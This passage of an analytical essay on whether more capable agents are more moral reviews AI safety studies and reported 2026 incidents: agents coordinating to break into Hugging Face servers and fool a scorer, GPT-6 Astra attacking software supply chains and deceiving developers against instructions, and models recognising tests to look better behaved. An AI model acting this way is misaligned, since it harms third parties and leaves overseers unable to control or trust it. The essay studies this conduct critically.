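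Training on a few thousand programming examples is unlikely to have changed GPT-4o's intelligence much. The experiment therefore comes closer than any of the clinical cases to changing an agent's character without changing its ability. But most of the model's answers remained normal, and giving a malicious answer is different from carrying out a malicious plan.

The result also gives some support to Railton, who thought that moral and general learning might have a common root. Training the model to write bad code made it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too, whereas a model that had learned only separate rules for separate topics would otherwise have behaved as before. The model's good and bad conduct therefore seem to depend on something more general. That would help developers if training in one kind of decency spread as easily, but it gives no reason to expect a more intelligent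 model to be decent without such training.

### Honesty under pressure

A model that says something false may be lying or mistaken. Larger models know more, so they can seem more honest just because they make fewer mistakes. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published the MASK benchmark to separate lies from mistakes. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say otherwise. For example, a model might answer correctly that a company has recalled a product, and then have to write to a worried customer as that company's publicist. If it denies the recall, the benchmark counts this as a lie because it contradicts the model's own belief.

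Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Many of the most capable models at the time lied readily under pressure. This is good evidence that knowing more does not make a model more honest, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which moral judgments are correct.

Lying under pressure is weaker evidence of bad motives, because the pressure often comes from the instructions. A model that lies for a company may be obedient rather than deceitful, and more capable models are generally better at following instructions. Affonso cites another experiment, by Nils Köbis and colleagues, in which models carried out 79% to 98% of requests to behave dishonestly, compared with 42% for people. Models' honesty may therefore depend heavily on who they are working for.

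### Whether abler models pursue goals more coherently

A model could also become more capable without its behaviour settling into any one pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues examined this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by dividing a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For example, two models might estimate the price of a $100 repair. One always says $110, and the other says $90 half the time and $110 the rest. Both are wrong by $10 every time, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. A customer might reasonably suspect the first model of favouring the garage, because it always overestimates, while the second model's errors don't seem to serve anyone's interests.

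The researchers define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Longer reasoning increased it. Larger models were usually more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. This matters for Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence, which concerns agents that pursue a goal consistently over a long time. A model that makes inconsistent mistakes would be bad at seizing resources for any purpose, though it could still do serious damage by accident.

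Incoherence is a share of the errors, however, so a larger model can be more incoherent and still make fewer mistakes of both kinds. It would then get closer to its goal more often than a smaller model. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to aim for it reliably.

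## What incidents and safety tests show about AI systems' motives

In a game, a language model chooses among a few fixed options for worthless points. Developers also run models as agents, giving them tools, such as the ability to run programs, and letting them work towards a goal for hours or days. An agent can find options that nobody listed and do real damage. Incidents and safety tests with agents therefore help show whether more able systems behave worse, and whether their motives are becoming easier or harder to see. In this section, ability means skill at long technical tasks, particularly breaking into computer systems.

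At the end of 2025 there was little misconduct to explain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but none of the models it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. There was much more misconduct the following summer.

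### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret code. By mistake, an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't let anyone in.

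OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that an automated scorer would fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the codes.

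Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
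| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check this sorting in detail, but nothing in it suggests that the agents wanted Hugging Face to suffer. Some of them also passed up chances to do more damage. One found that it could delete or restart machines that Hugging Face was using, an opportunity a hostile agent would have welcomed. It held back on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen login details. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but it first asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one of them objected.

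Most of the agents behaved as if Hugging Face's interests mattered very little. The company might have had something they could use, so they took what they could reach. This behavior resembles Bostrom's system that calculates pi, and their interest in login details and infrastructure fits instrumental convergence. The agents also cared more about passing than about doing what OpenAI had asked. An agent that wanted to serve OpenAI could have reported that its task was impossible.

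Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. The agents had a fair amount of moral competence, but it rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That is close to Schwitzgebel's suggestion that people aim to be about as good as those around them. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

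### Generosity among the agents

The agents treated one another much better than they treated Hugging Face. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of the free-riding that o1 had shown in public goods games. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail.

These sacrifices may have required very little concern for others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and that an experiment which ends its own run would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.05 of a pass and the others gain 2 between them, so by the formula from the worked example it volunteers if

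2*w* > 0.05

or in other words if *w* is above 0.025. Many volunteers did think they had already spoiled their own chances. One with plenty of time left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent cancelled its experiment after deciding that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. A small positive weight on other agents would explain both decisions.

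Training may also explain the generosity. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. The investigation did not cover how training produced any of this behaviour.

### Whether ability exposed a motive

About 20% of the agents exchanging messages were taking part in the attack until one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, and soon more than 90% were. If an agent takes an option as soon as it learns of it, it was probably already willing to, as the three-year-olds who learned to lie about the sweets seem to have been. But the agents also saw hundreds of their peers taking the option, and some received assignments from agents organising the attack. So what counted as normal also changed, much as it may have for List's dictators.

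It is harder to tell whether more capable agents were more willing to join. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. We can't tell which model was more likely to join without knowing how many copies of each OpenAI started and how many had impossible tasks. Ability did matter in another way, because a less capable agent could not have broken into Hugging Face even if it had wanted to.

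The agents were unusually open about their reasoning and wrote out their plans in plain words. The researchers found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive humans rather than the scorer. But the three researchers could not read all the records, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately. The overall account therefore depends on Sol's doubtful judgement, even though any single agent's stated reasons are easy to understand.

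### Attempts and successes

AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two simulated computer networks, in a test of seven models over 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some attacked real targets outside the exercise. Most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with a few from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the software developer Simon Willison. He found this unsurprising, since AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing the objective it was given. Here too, agents did harm while pursuing a task, without any evident wish to hurt anyone.

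AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. It looked for unrequested supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

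It is tempting to conclude that Astra was more than four times as willing to attack. But to complete an attack, a model has to try and then succeed, so

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate among attempts

Very different combinations of willingness and ability would produce the same two completion rates. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| What changed | Sol: tried, then succeeded | Astra: tried, then succeeded |
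|---|---|---|
| Only ability rose | 30%, 21% | 30%, 97.3% |
| Only willingness rose | 7%, 90% | 32.4%, 90% |
| Ability rose and willingness fell | 60%, 10.5% | 30%, 97.3% |

In every row, the completion rates are 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra. In the last row, Astra is half as willing to attack as Sol but completes more than four times as many attacks. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, which could reflect restraint or frequent attempts that all failed. A model must have tried to attack in at least as many runs as it completed an attack, so Astra tried in at least 29.2% of runs.

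Ability rose between Sol and Astra. In December 2026, AISI published results from a test in which it told the models to break into a better-defended simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. Because AISI had assigned the attack, willingness is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Breaking into a network takes different skills from planting code in someone else's software, so these results can't fill in the missing success rates, but they make a large rise in ability, like the one in the first row, quite believable.

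Some evidence suggests that willingness rose as well. AISI found that Astra took various unsanctioned steps, such as creating false identities and deceiving software developers, more often than the two earlier models. Agents take these steps before an attack succeeds, so counting them comes closer to counting attempts. But some of the steps also require skill, and a weak agent may give up before doing anything noticeable.

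Researchers could directly separate how often a model tries an attack from how able it is to complete one by assigning the same supply chain attack to each model and measuring how often it succeeds. If Sol succeeded 21% of the time when told to attack, and completed the attack in 6.3% of runs when nobody had asked, it would have tried in about 30% of the runs where nobody had asked. This assumes that a model tries equally hard in both cases.

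Even attempt rates wouldn't measure motive directly. A more capable model, like the system that calculates pi, may try more often because it finds more opportunities or predicts that more of them will succeed, while giving people's interests the same weight as a less capable model does.

### Instructions and permission

Astra may have misunderstood what AISI allowed, but that can't easily explain every attack. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the simulation were in scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified the attack as not dangerous or not forbidden.

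Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither earlier model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even though it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that Astra recognised a limit, and it gave a supervisor the chance to refuse. The requests made the more capable model's intentions easier to see, but it behaved no more safely when nobody was there to answer.

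For this test, AISI switched off the filters that block hacking, drew on information from earlier incidents, and gave Astra a summary of previous failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something more drastic. The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the company for omitting the outside findings. OpenAI's description and the outside findings could both be accurate if Astra keeps to its limits more reliably than Sol in most situations but is more dangerous when it breaks them.

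### Developers' assessments of their own models

Developers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions or values they tried to give it. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company calling Mythos its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". The company also thought Mythos probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions it misbehaves.

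A new model can be better behaved than the old one and still be more dangerous. Suppose it misbehaves a tenth as often but does 50 times as much damage each time. The expected damage is then five times as great. We therefore can't tell whether AI's motives are getting worse just from whether it is becoming more dangerous.

Anthropic's other assessments do not show its models' conduct getting steadily worse. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5 and had a similarly low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, though some kinds had increased. It judged the risk from misalignment in Opus 4.8 to be "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for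 Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties.

Anthropic made these judgements about its own products, and "very low" is not a measured frequency. It had also trained the models to behave well. If a more capable model misbehaves no more often than its predecessor, greater ability may have had no harmful effect, or better training may have offset one. OpenAI likewise credits new training techniques with making Astra much harder than Sol to trick into breaking its rules. This resistance protects against bad users, but it would not stop a model from attacking someone on its own initiative.

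### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't say so in its answers, according to analysis quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model's internal state that represented being tested, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, which suggests that the model behaves somewhat better when it recognises a test.

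A hypothetical example shows how this could distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 4% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

If a later version recognises 95% of tests, the tests will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.2%. That version will look better behaved, but it would still misbehave 4% of the time in real use. Concealment would produce this pattern, because the abler model has the same motives but a better record under observation. The model need not plan to deceive anyone, just as many drivers slow down when they see a speed camera without deciding to mislead the police.

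thezvi expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less, partly because the fact will be too obvious to be worth stating. If so, reading a model's written reasoning will become a worse way to find out what it thinks is going on. AISI has also warned that monitoring could become less reliable as models become harder to oversee.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its results on Astra, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A person who would never rob a shop may do so in a video game. If Astra thought the developers it deceived were imaginary, its attacks are weaker evidence of indifference to real people. The Hugging Face incident makes this less reassuring, because the agents knew they were in a test and attacked a real company anyway.

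### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers can also look for motives inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a way to translate this state into words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

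They start by measuring how a small change in the state at one layer would change the state at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

*J* = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the model's general tendency to use a word. To read a particular state, the researchers multiply it by *J*, then apply the step the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words form a short description of what the model has in mind, in a functional sense. The researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

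When Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the model's internal state even when its answer gave no sign of them. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared too, which suggests that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden malicious behaviour sometimes emerged. They also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model that training had made prone to writing malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in another that had learned in training to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it.

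A model might register "manipulation" because it is planning to manipulate someone, because it has noticed someone else doing so, or because it is considering the idea and about to reject it, so the word alone does not establish a motive. If removing a representation changes the model's behaviour, that is better evidence, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. But removing part of a model's state could also disrupt its behaviour in other ways, so a fair test would compare this with removing something unrelated. The researchers knew what was wrong with the two badly trained models before they looked, and finding an unsuspected fault would be more impressive. The method also misses many ideas that take more than one word to express, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete.

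Still, this gives observers evidence they don't have with people, since nobody could read the word "trick" in a polite swindler's mind. If such methods improve faster than models learn to behave well only when watched, the motives of more capable models could become easier to see even as their behavior in tests becomes less informative.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but did not train it on how to act otherwise. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. In those situations, words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its internal state, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

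Learning what to say about right and wrong affected what this model did. This is evidence against expecting a language model to resemble the amoral professor, who explains ethics perfectly and ignores it. But the effect came from training designed to produce it, not from greater ability. Although the Hugging Face agents raised ethical objections in their own reasoning, most of them went ahead with the attack.

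## What people infer about the morals of intelligent agents

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could read what the agents had written. Most people who meet a clever stranger or use a clever machine have much less evidence, so they rely on assumptions about which qualities go together. Many people seem to assume that an intelligent agent is more likely to be good. Many also assume that someone who thinks the worst of other people is probably clever. In the experiments below, intelligence means how the researchers described an invented agent's abilities to participants, and in the surveys it means a test score.

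### Warmth, competence and the halo effect

According to research Myers and Everett summarise, people judge a stranger by asking whether he wishes them harm and whether he could do any. Psychologists call the judgement of his intentions warmth or morality, and the judgement of his abilities competence. Some now also separate warmth from morality, because friendliness and honesty don't always go together.

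A person can be brilliant and callous, but an impression of one quality often affects impressions of others, which psychologists call the halo effect. A teacher who admires a pupil's neat handwriting may also think his argument is better than it is. Myers and Everett cite experiments in which people judged someone who had behaved immorally to be less competent, even though they said that moral character should not affect how well a person does a job. Part of the reason seems to be that bad conduct looks like a lack of social intelligence. For example, a man who humiliates a colleague in a meeting may be malicious, or he may not understand how he comes across.

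### Raising intelligence alone

Myers and Everett studied the opposite inference, from ability to character, in nine experiments with 3,895 participants and preregistered analysis plans. In the five main experiments, people read about a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated the agent either extremely high or very low in intelligence, and were asked to suppose that the experts were right. Others read that Tom went from very low to superhuman intelligence after taking a pill, or that OmegaAI made the same leap after a breakthrough in machine learning. These stories did not mention any change in the agent's character.

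People nevertheless expected its character to improve. In one of these before-and-after experiments, Tom's average morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation, using the questions described at the start, because participants might have meant only that a cleverer agent would know more about right and wrong. They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which should have discouraged them from assuming the goal was good. The table shows the changes in ratings estimated by the researchers' statistical model for Study 2b, a before-and-after experiment with 362 people.

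| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The rise in Tom's trustworthiness could easily be chance, but the rise in motivation was clear for both agents. It was 0.56 times the standard deviation of the changes for Tom and 1.07 times for OmegaAI. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 71% of the people who read about Tom and about 86% of those who read about OmegaAI thought the agent would care more about others after becoming more intelligent.

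In a before-and-after design, people rate an agent's concern for others twice and may assume that it is supposed to have changed. But Myers and Everett found the same inference when each person read about only one level of intelligence. There, the described level accounted for about half of the variation in perceived competence and 16% of the variation in perceived motivation, leaving aside differences between Tom and OmegaAI. So people distinguished competence from motivation but expected intelligence to increase both.

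The evidence that the rise was larger for OmegaAI than for Tom is weaker. The difference did not appear when each person read about only one level of intelligence. It also disappeared in Study 3, where 365 people said directly how much the leap in intelligence had changed the agent's motivation. The standardised effects in that study were 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom.

Myers and Everett suggest that people think of human goodness as natural and intuitive, whereas a machine would have to work out what is right. Another possible explanation is the wording of the motivation questions. One asked how fair the agent was, including whether it was unbiased and impartial, and someone might expect a machine that calculates better to be more impartial without supposing that it cares about anybody.

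Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo effect can't explain their results, because it should raise every rating by a similar amount. In the experiment that also raised the agent's morality, becoming more moral made Tom seem about 0.55 points more intelligent, while becoming more intelligent made him seem only 0.22 points more moral. For OmegaAI, the two effects were nearly equal, at about 1.0 and 1.1 points. This counts against a uniform halo. But a halo could be stronger for an unfamiliar agent, because people have less other information to correct it with, so it may still explain part of the pattern.

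### Trust and danger

People can infer that an intelligent agent is good and still fear it. The main experiments had different results on whether greater intelligence makes an agent seem more dangerous.

| Experiment | Effect on danger from Tom | Effect on danger from OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (high or low intelligence) | Less dangerous | No effect |
| Study 1b (before and after) | More dangerous | No reduction |
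| Study 2a (high or low intelligence) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Study 2b (before and after) | More dangerous | Slightly less dangerous |
| Study 3 (direct question about change) | More dangerous | More dangerous |

The evidence for the fall in Study 2b is weak. Myers and Everett calculated that their data were about as likely if the danger had not changed as if it had. The evidence for the rise in Study 3 is very strong. Myers and Everett asked about danger differently in the two studies, which may explain some of the disagreement. In Study 2b, people first rated an AI system with very low intelligence, which might seem dangerous because it would make mistakes, like a driverless car that can't tell a child from a plastic bag. In Study 3, people had to say how the breakthrough itself had changed the danger, which probably made them think about the system's new powers.

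Myers and Everett suggest instead that intelligence affects fear in two opposing ways. It makes an agent seem more able to do harm but also more concerned to avoid it, and the balance varies between experiments. Study 3 gives this explanation some support. People who expected the agent's motives to improve more expected the danger to rise less (*p* = 0.038), but expected competence made no clear difference.

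The same people trusted the agent more if they thought its motivation had improved. Among those who expected the same improvement in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in competence trusted it slightly less (*p* = 0.035). That is a sensible reaction to someone like the estate agent who knows exactly which clause will ruin the tenant. An agent's knowledge of right and wrong is reassuring mainly to people who think it will act on that knowledge.

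People can also consider something both trustworthy and dangerous without contradicting themselves, as they do with a good chainsaw. The trust question didn't specify what participants would trust the agent to do. Some may have meant that a more intelligent OmegaAI would give more accurate answers, which would not be a mistake about its motives.

### How far the results go

In most of the before-and-after experiments, OmegaAI starts with very low intelligence, which probably makes the effect look larger. People may think that a very stupid machine can't care about anything but a clever one could. In a pilot experiment in the paper's supplement, Myers and Everett described OmegaAI as similar to existing systems such as ChatGPT before a breakthrough made it superintelligent. Its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. People may therefore see a large moral difference between a stupid machine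 and a clever one, but only a small one between a clever machine and a brilliant one, and this second comparison matters more for future AI systems.

Ratings of machines' morals were also low throughout. In another pilot, people read either that AI would soon surpass human intelligence or that it would never come close. The first group rated AI's future morality at 3.20, and the second rated it at 2.57. On a second scale, where 0 meant as moral as a human and −3 meant much less moral, the ratings were −1.16 and −1.65. Both groups expected AI to be less moral than humans, but the group that read it would surpass human intelligence expected a smaller gap.

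A third pilot produced a bigger difference, 3.65 against 2.72, but the intelligent system in that pilot had identified a promising vaccine. Myers and Everett acknowledge that people may have given it moral credit for helping the sick, so they described intelligence in general terms in their later experiments.

All the participants were recruited online in Britain and judged agents they had read about for a minute or two. Someone who has used an AI system at work for a year has seen it make mistakes, flatter her or refuse a request, and may give its intelligence much less weight when she judges its character. Myers and Everett suggest testing whether people draw the same conclusions after watching an AI system make decisions. Until then, the experiments are good evidence of what people assume when they know little about an agent except how intelligent it is, but weaker evidence of how they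 treat the systems they use.

### Unease about enhanced people

*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments about brain implants that improve memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. People generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of those that brought someone up to the best human performance, but they were more opposed to implants that made someone superhuman.

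Myers and Everett describe this work as linking superhuman ability with perceived immorality and with dehumanisation, which means seeing someone as less than fully human. Koverola and colleagues asked whether people approved of the implants and considered them fair. Someone can disapprove of an enhancement without expecting the enhanced person to be selfish, so the apparent conflict with Myers and Everett's own results may not be real.

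Other results suggest that people were reacting more to the implants than to intelligence. People who condemned the implants tended to be more easily disgusted by sexual matters and to hold more conservative moral views, while people familiar with science fiction were more approving. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* reports that people were less willing to use brain implants or similar devices to improve their thinking than to improve their movement or senses. One explanation it offers is that people regard the brain as the seat of identity and moral agency, so changing it seems to change the person.

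Myers and Everett suggest that enhancing a human raises worries about purity and naturalness that don't apply to a machine. These worries can't be the whole explanation, because Tom's pill was artificial too, and it made him seem slightly more moral. But Tom started with very low intelligence, so readers may have seen the pill partly as a treatment, and participants in the implant experiments also accepted treatment. Unease about the pill could still help explain why Tom's perceived motivation rose less than OmegaAI's, and why he seemed more dangerous after taking it but not when he was simply described as intelligent.

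### The belief that cynics are clever

Many people also seem to associate intelligence with cynicism. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, define cynicism as the belief that self-interest is the ultimate motive behind everything people do, including their apparently good deeds. In an online experiment, they described a cynic and a non-cynic to 195 people and asked which should do each task on a list. Participants chose the cynic 70% of the time for intellectual tasks, such as solving a maths problem or proofreading an essay, but 6% of the time for social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Participants who weren't cynical themselves had the same preferences.

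How strongly participants preferred the cynic for intellectual tasks depended on how the two people were described. The non-cynic in this experiment had an "idealistic" view of human nature, which may have sounded naive. When Stavrova and Ehlebracht changed the word to "positive" and left out the social tasks, participants chose the cynic only 56% of the time. German students who saw the two people's answers to a questionnaire chose the cynic for 62% of intellectual tasks. British adults who could pick any mixture of the two types wanted someone 56% like the cynic. Participants in all three countries therefore preferred the cynic, but sometimes only slightly.

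Stavrova and Ehlebracht then compared the belief with test results and found that cynics tended to do worse. Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism correlated at −0.25 with an overall measure of reasoning, reading, mathematics and other skills. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for education, income, personality and whether German was the person's first language. In another German survey, teenagers who did better on a reasoning test at 16 to 18 were less cynical one to seven years later, with a correlation of −0.17. But nobody had measured their cynicism when they took the test, so the less able teenagers may already have been more cynical.

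The largest comparison used an international survey of 192,115 adults in 30 countries. On average, cynicism correlated at −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy. Of two people picked at random from a typical country in the survey, the more cynical one would be the better reader about 45% of the time. The correlation varied widely between countries. The first column of figures below measures the rule of law and control of corruption, with higher values for better-governed countries.

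| Country | Quality of government | Correlation of cynicism with literacy | Correlation of cynicism with numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.10 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| Singapore | 1.93 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 1.72 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| United States | 1.47 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Chile | 1.42 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Greece | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Russia | −0.81 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Stavrova and Ehlebracht explain the variation by suggesting that able people are cynical when their surroundings justify it, while less able people are cynical everywhere because they can't easily tell whom to trust. According to their model, people with literacy well above their country's average would score about 0.9 points higher on a cynicism scale from 1 to 5 in a country governed like Russia than in one governed like Denmark. For people with literacy well below average, the difference would be about 0.55 points.

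This fits the general pattern, but Singapore is very well governed and shows no negative link, and Chile shows only a weak one, so something besides corruption must matter. The survey also compared different people in different countries, so it doesn't show that individuals adjust their views. An able person in Denmark may be less cynical because he has a secure job and honest neighbours, rather than because he has judged the country correctly.

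The wording of the international survey may have strengthened the negative correlations too. Both questions asked whether people agreed with a cynical statement, such as that others will take advantage of you if you aren't careful. If less literate people agree more readily with any statement, they will look more cynical than they are. But the survey of German adults asked people to choose between opposing views, such as whether most people try to be fair or would take advantage, and it found a stronger link, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

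People may overrate cynics partly because the harm cynicism does is hard to see. A landlady who rejects every applicant without a perfect record never meets the many who would have paid on time, while a less strict neighbour remembers the one tenant who left owing six months' rent. Someone who defects at once in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may lose a willing partner, but he sees only that the partner soon defects too, which seems to confirm that he was right. Stavrova and Ehlebracht also blame fiction, where brilliant cynics such as Sherlock Holmes encounter unusually many murderers, so their suspicion is more often justified.

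### How people can hold both beliefs

People expect intelligent agents to be more moral and also expect cynics to be more intelligent. These expectations are compatible because someone can believe that other people are selfish without being selfish themselves. In the worked example, a selfish agent gives other people's welfare a low *w*, and a cynic thinks that everyone else does. A hospice nurse may believe that most people would lie for money and still give up her weekends for her patients. A confidence trickster may be entirely selfish and depend on other people being generous and trusting. Selfish people may often be cynics too, especially if people expect others to resemble themselves, but neither trait implies the other.

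Participants' choices for the social tasks show that they did think cynics lacked warmth, but the beliefs don't contradict each other. Someone could think that clever people are usually decent, that lawyers are usually clever, and that lawyers are less decent than most, as long as she saw lawyers as an exception. She could think the same about cynics.

Myers and Everett described an agent's intelligence and asked people about its character, while Stavrova and Ehlebracht described a person's opinion of others and asked about his intelligence. Nobody in either set of experiments judged an intelligent cynic's morals. People might well trust him less than an intelligent optimist, because they could suspect that he learned about selfishness by being selfish himself.

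### When the inference is reasonable

It is usually sensible to infer moral competence from intelligence, but riskier to infer moral motivation. Among people, the link between intelligence and antisocial traits is so weak that a stranger's intelligence should barely change anyone's opinion of his character. It might be a reasonable tiebreaker when nothing else is known, but a reference from a former employer would be far more informative.

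The inference can also mislead when a clever agent has something to gain by seeming good, even if clever agents are better on average. Suppose a charity is interviewing candidates for treasurer, and 10% of the ordinary candidates would steal but only 5% of the very clever ones would. Honest candidates of either kind pass the interview 95% of the time. An ordinary thief passes 30% of the time, but a clever thief works out what the panel wants to hear and passes 90% of the time. About 3.4% of the ordinary candidates who pass are thieves, compared with 4.7% of the clever ones. The panel should therefore trust the clever candidates more before the interview, but slightly less than the ordinary ones among those who pass.

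Myers and Everett accept that the inference may be roughly correct for current AI systems, but they attribute any accuracy to safety training rather than intelligence. Someone who judged a system by intelligence alone would have no warning if its developer had skipped that training. Myers and Everett also doubt that such training gives a model real concern for anyone, rather than just behaviour that people approve of.

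They worry that voters and officials who think smarter systems automatically become safer may stop demanding the work that makes this belief roughly true. This is possible, but the experiments didn't ask participants what safety measures they wanted. Many participants who expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about others also expected it to be more dangerous, which might be enough to make them want it supervised.

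## Projecting one's own motives onto other minds

People can guess how a stranger will behave by asking what they would do in his place. Psychologists call the tendency to expect others to share one's own traits, motives or choices social projection. In 1931 Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from other students. If people judge machines the same way, their predictions about AI may reflect their own motives. Several well-known writers have accused people who fear AI of projecting their own motives onto it.

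### How much people project

In *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House described asking Stanford students what they would do in various situations and how many of their peers would do the same. To make one of the choices real, an experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and told them they could refuse.

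| Choice | Students who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use their praise in an advertisement | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Wear the sandwich board (real choice) | 60% | 62% | 33% |

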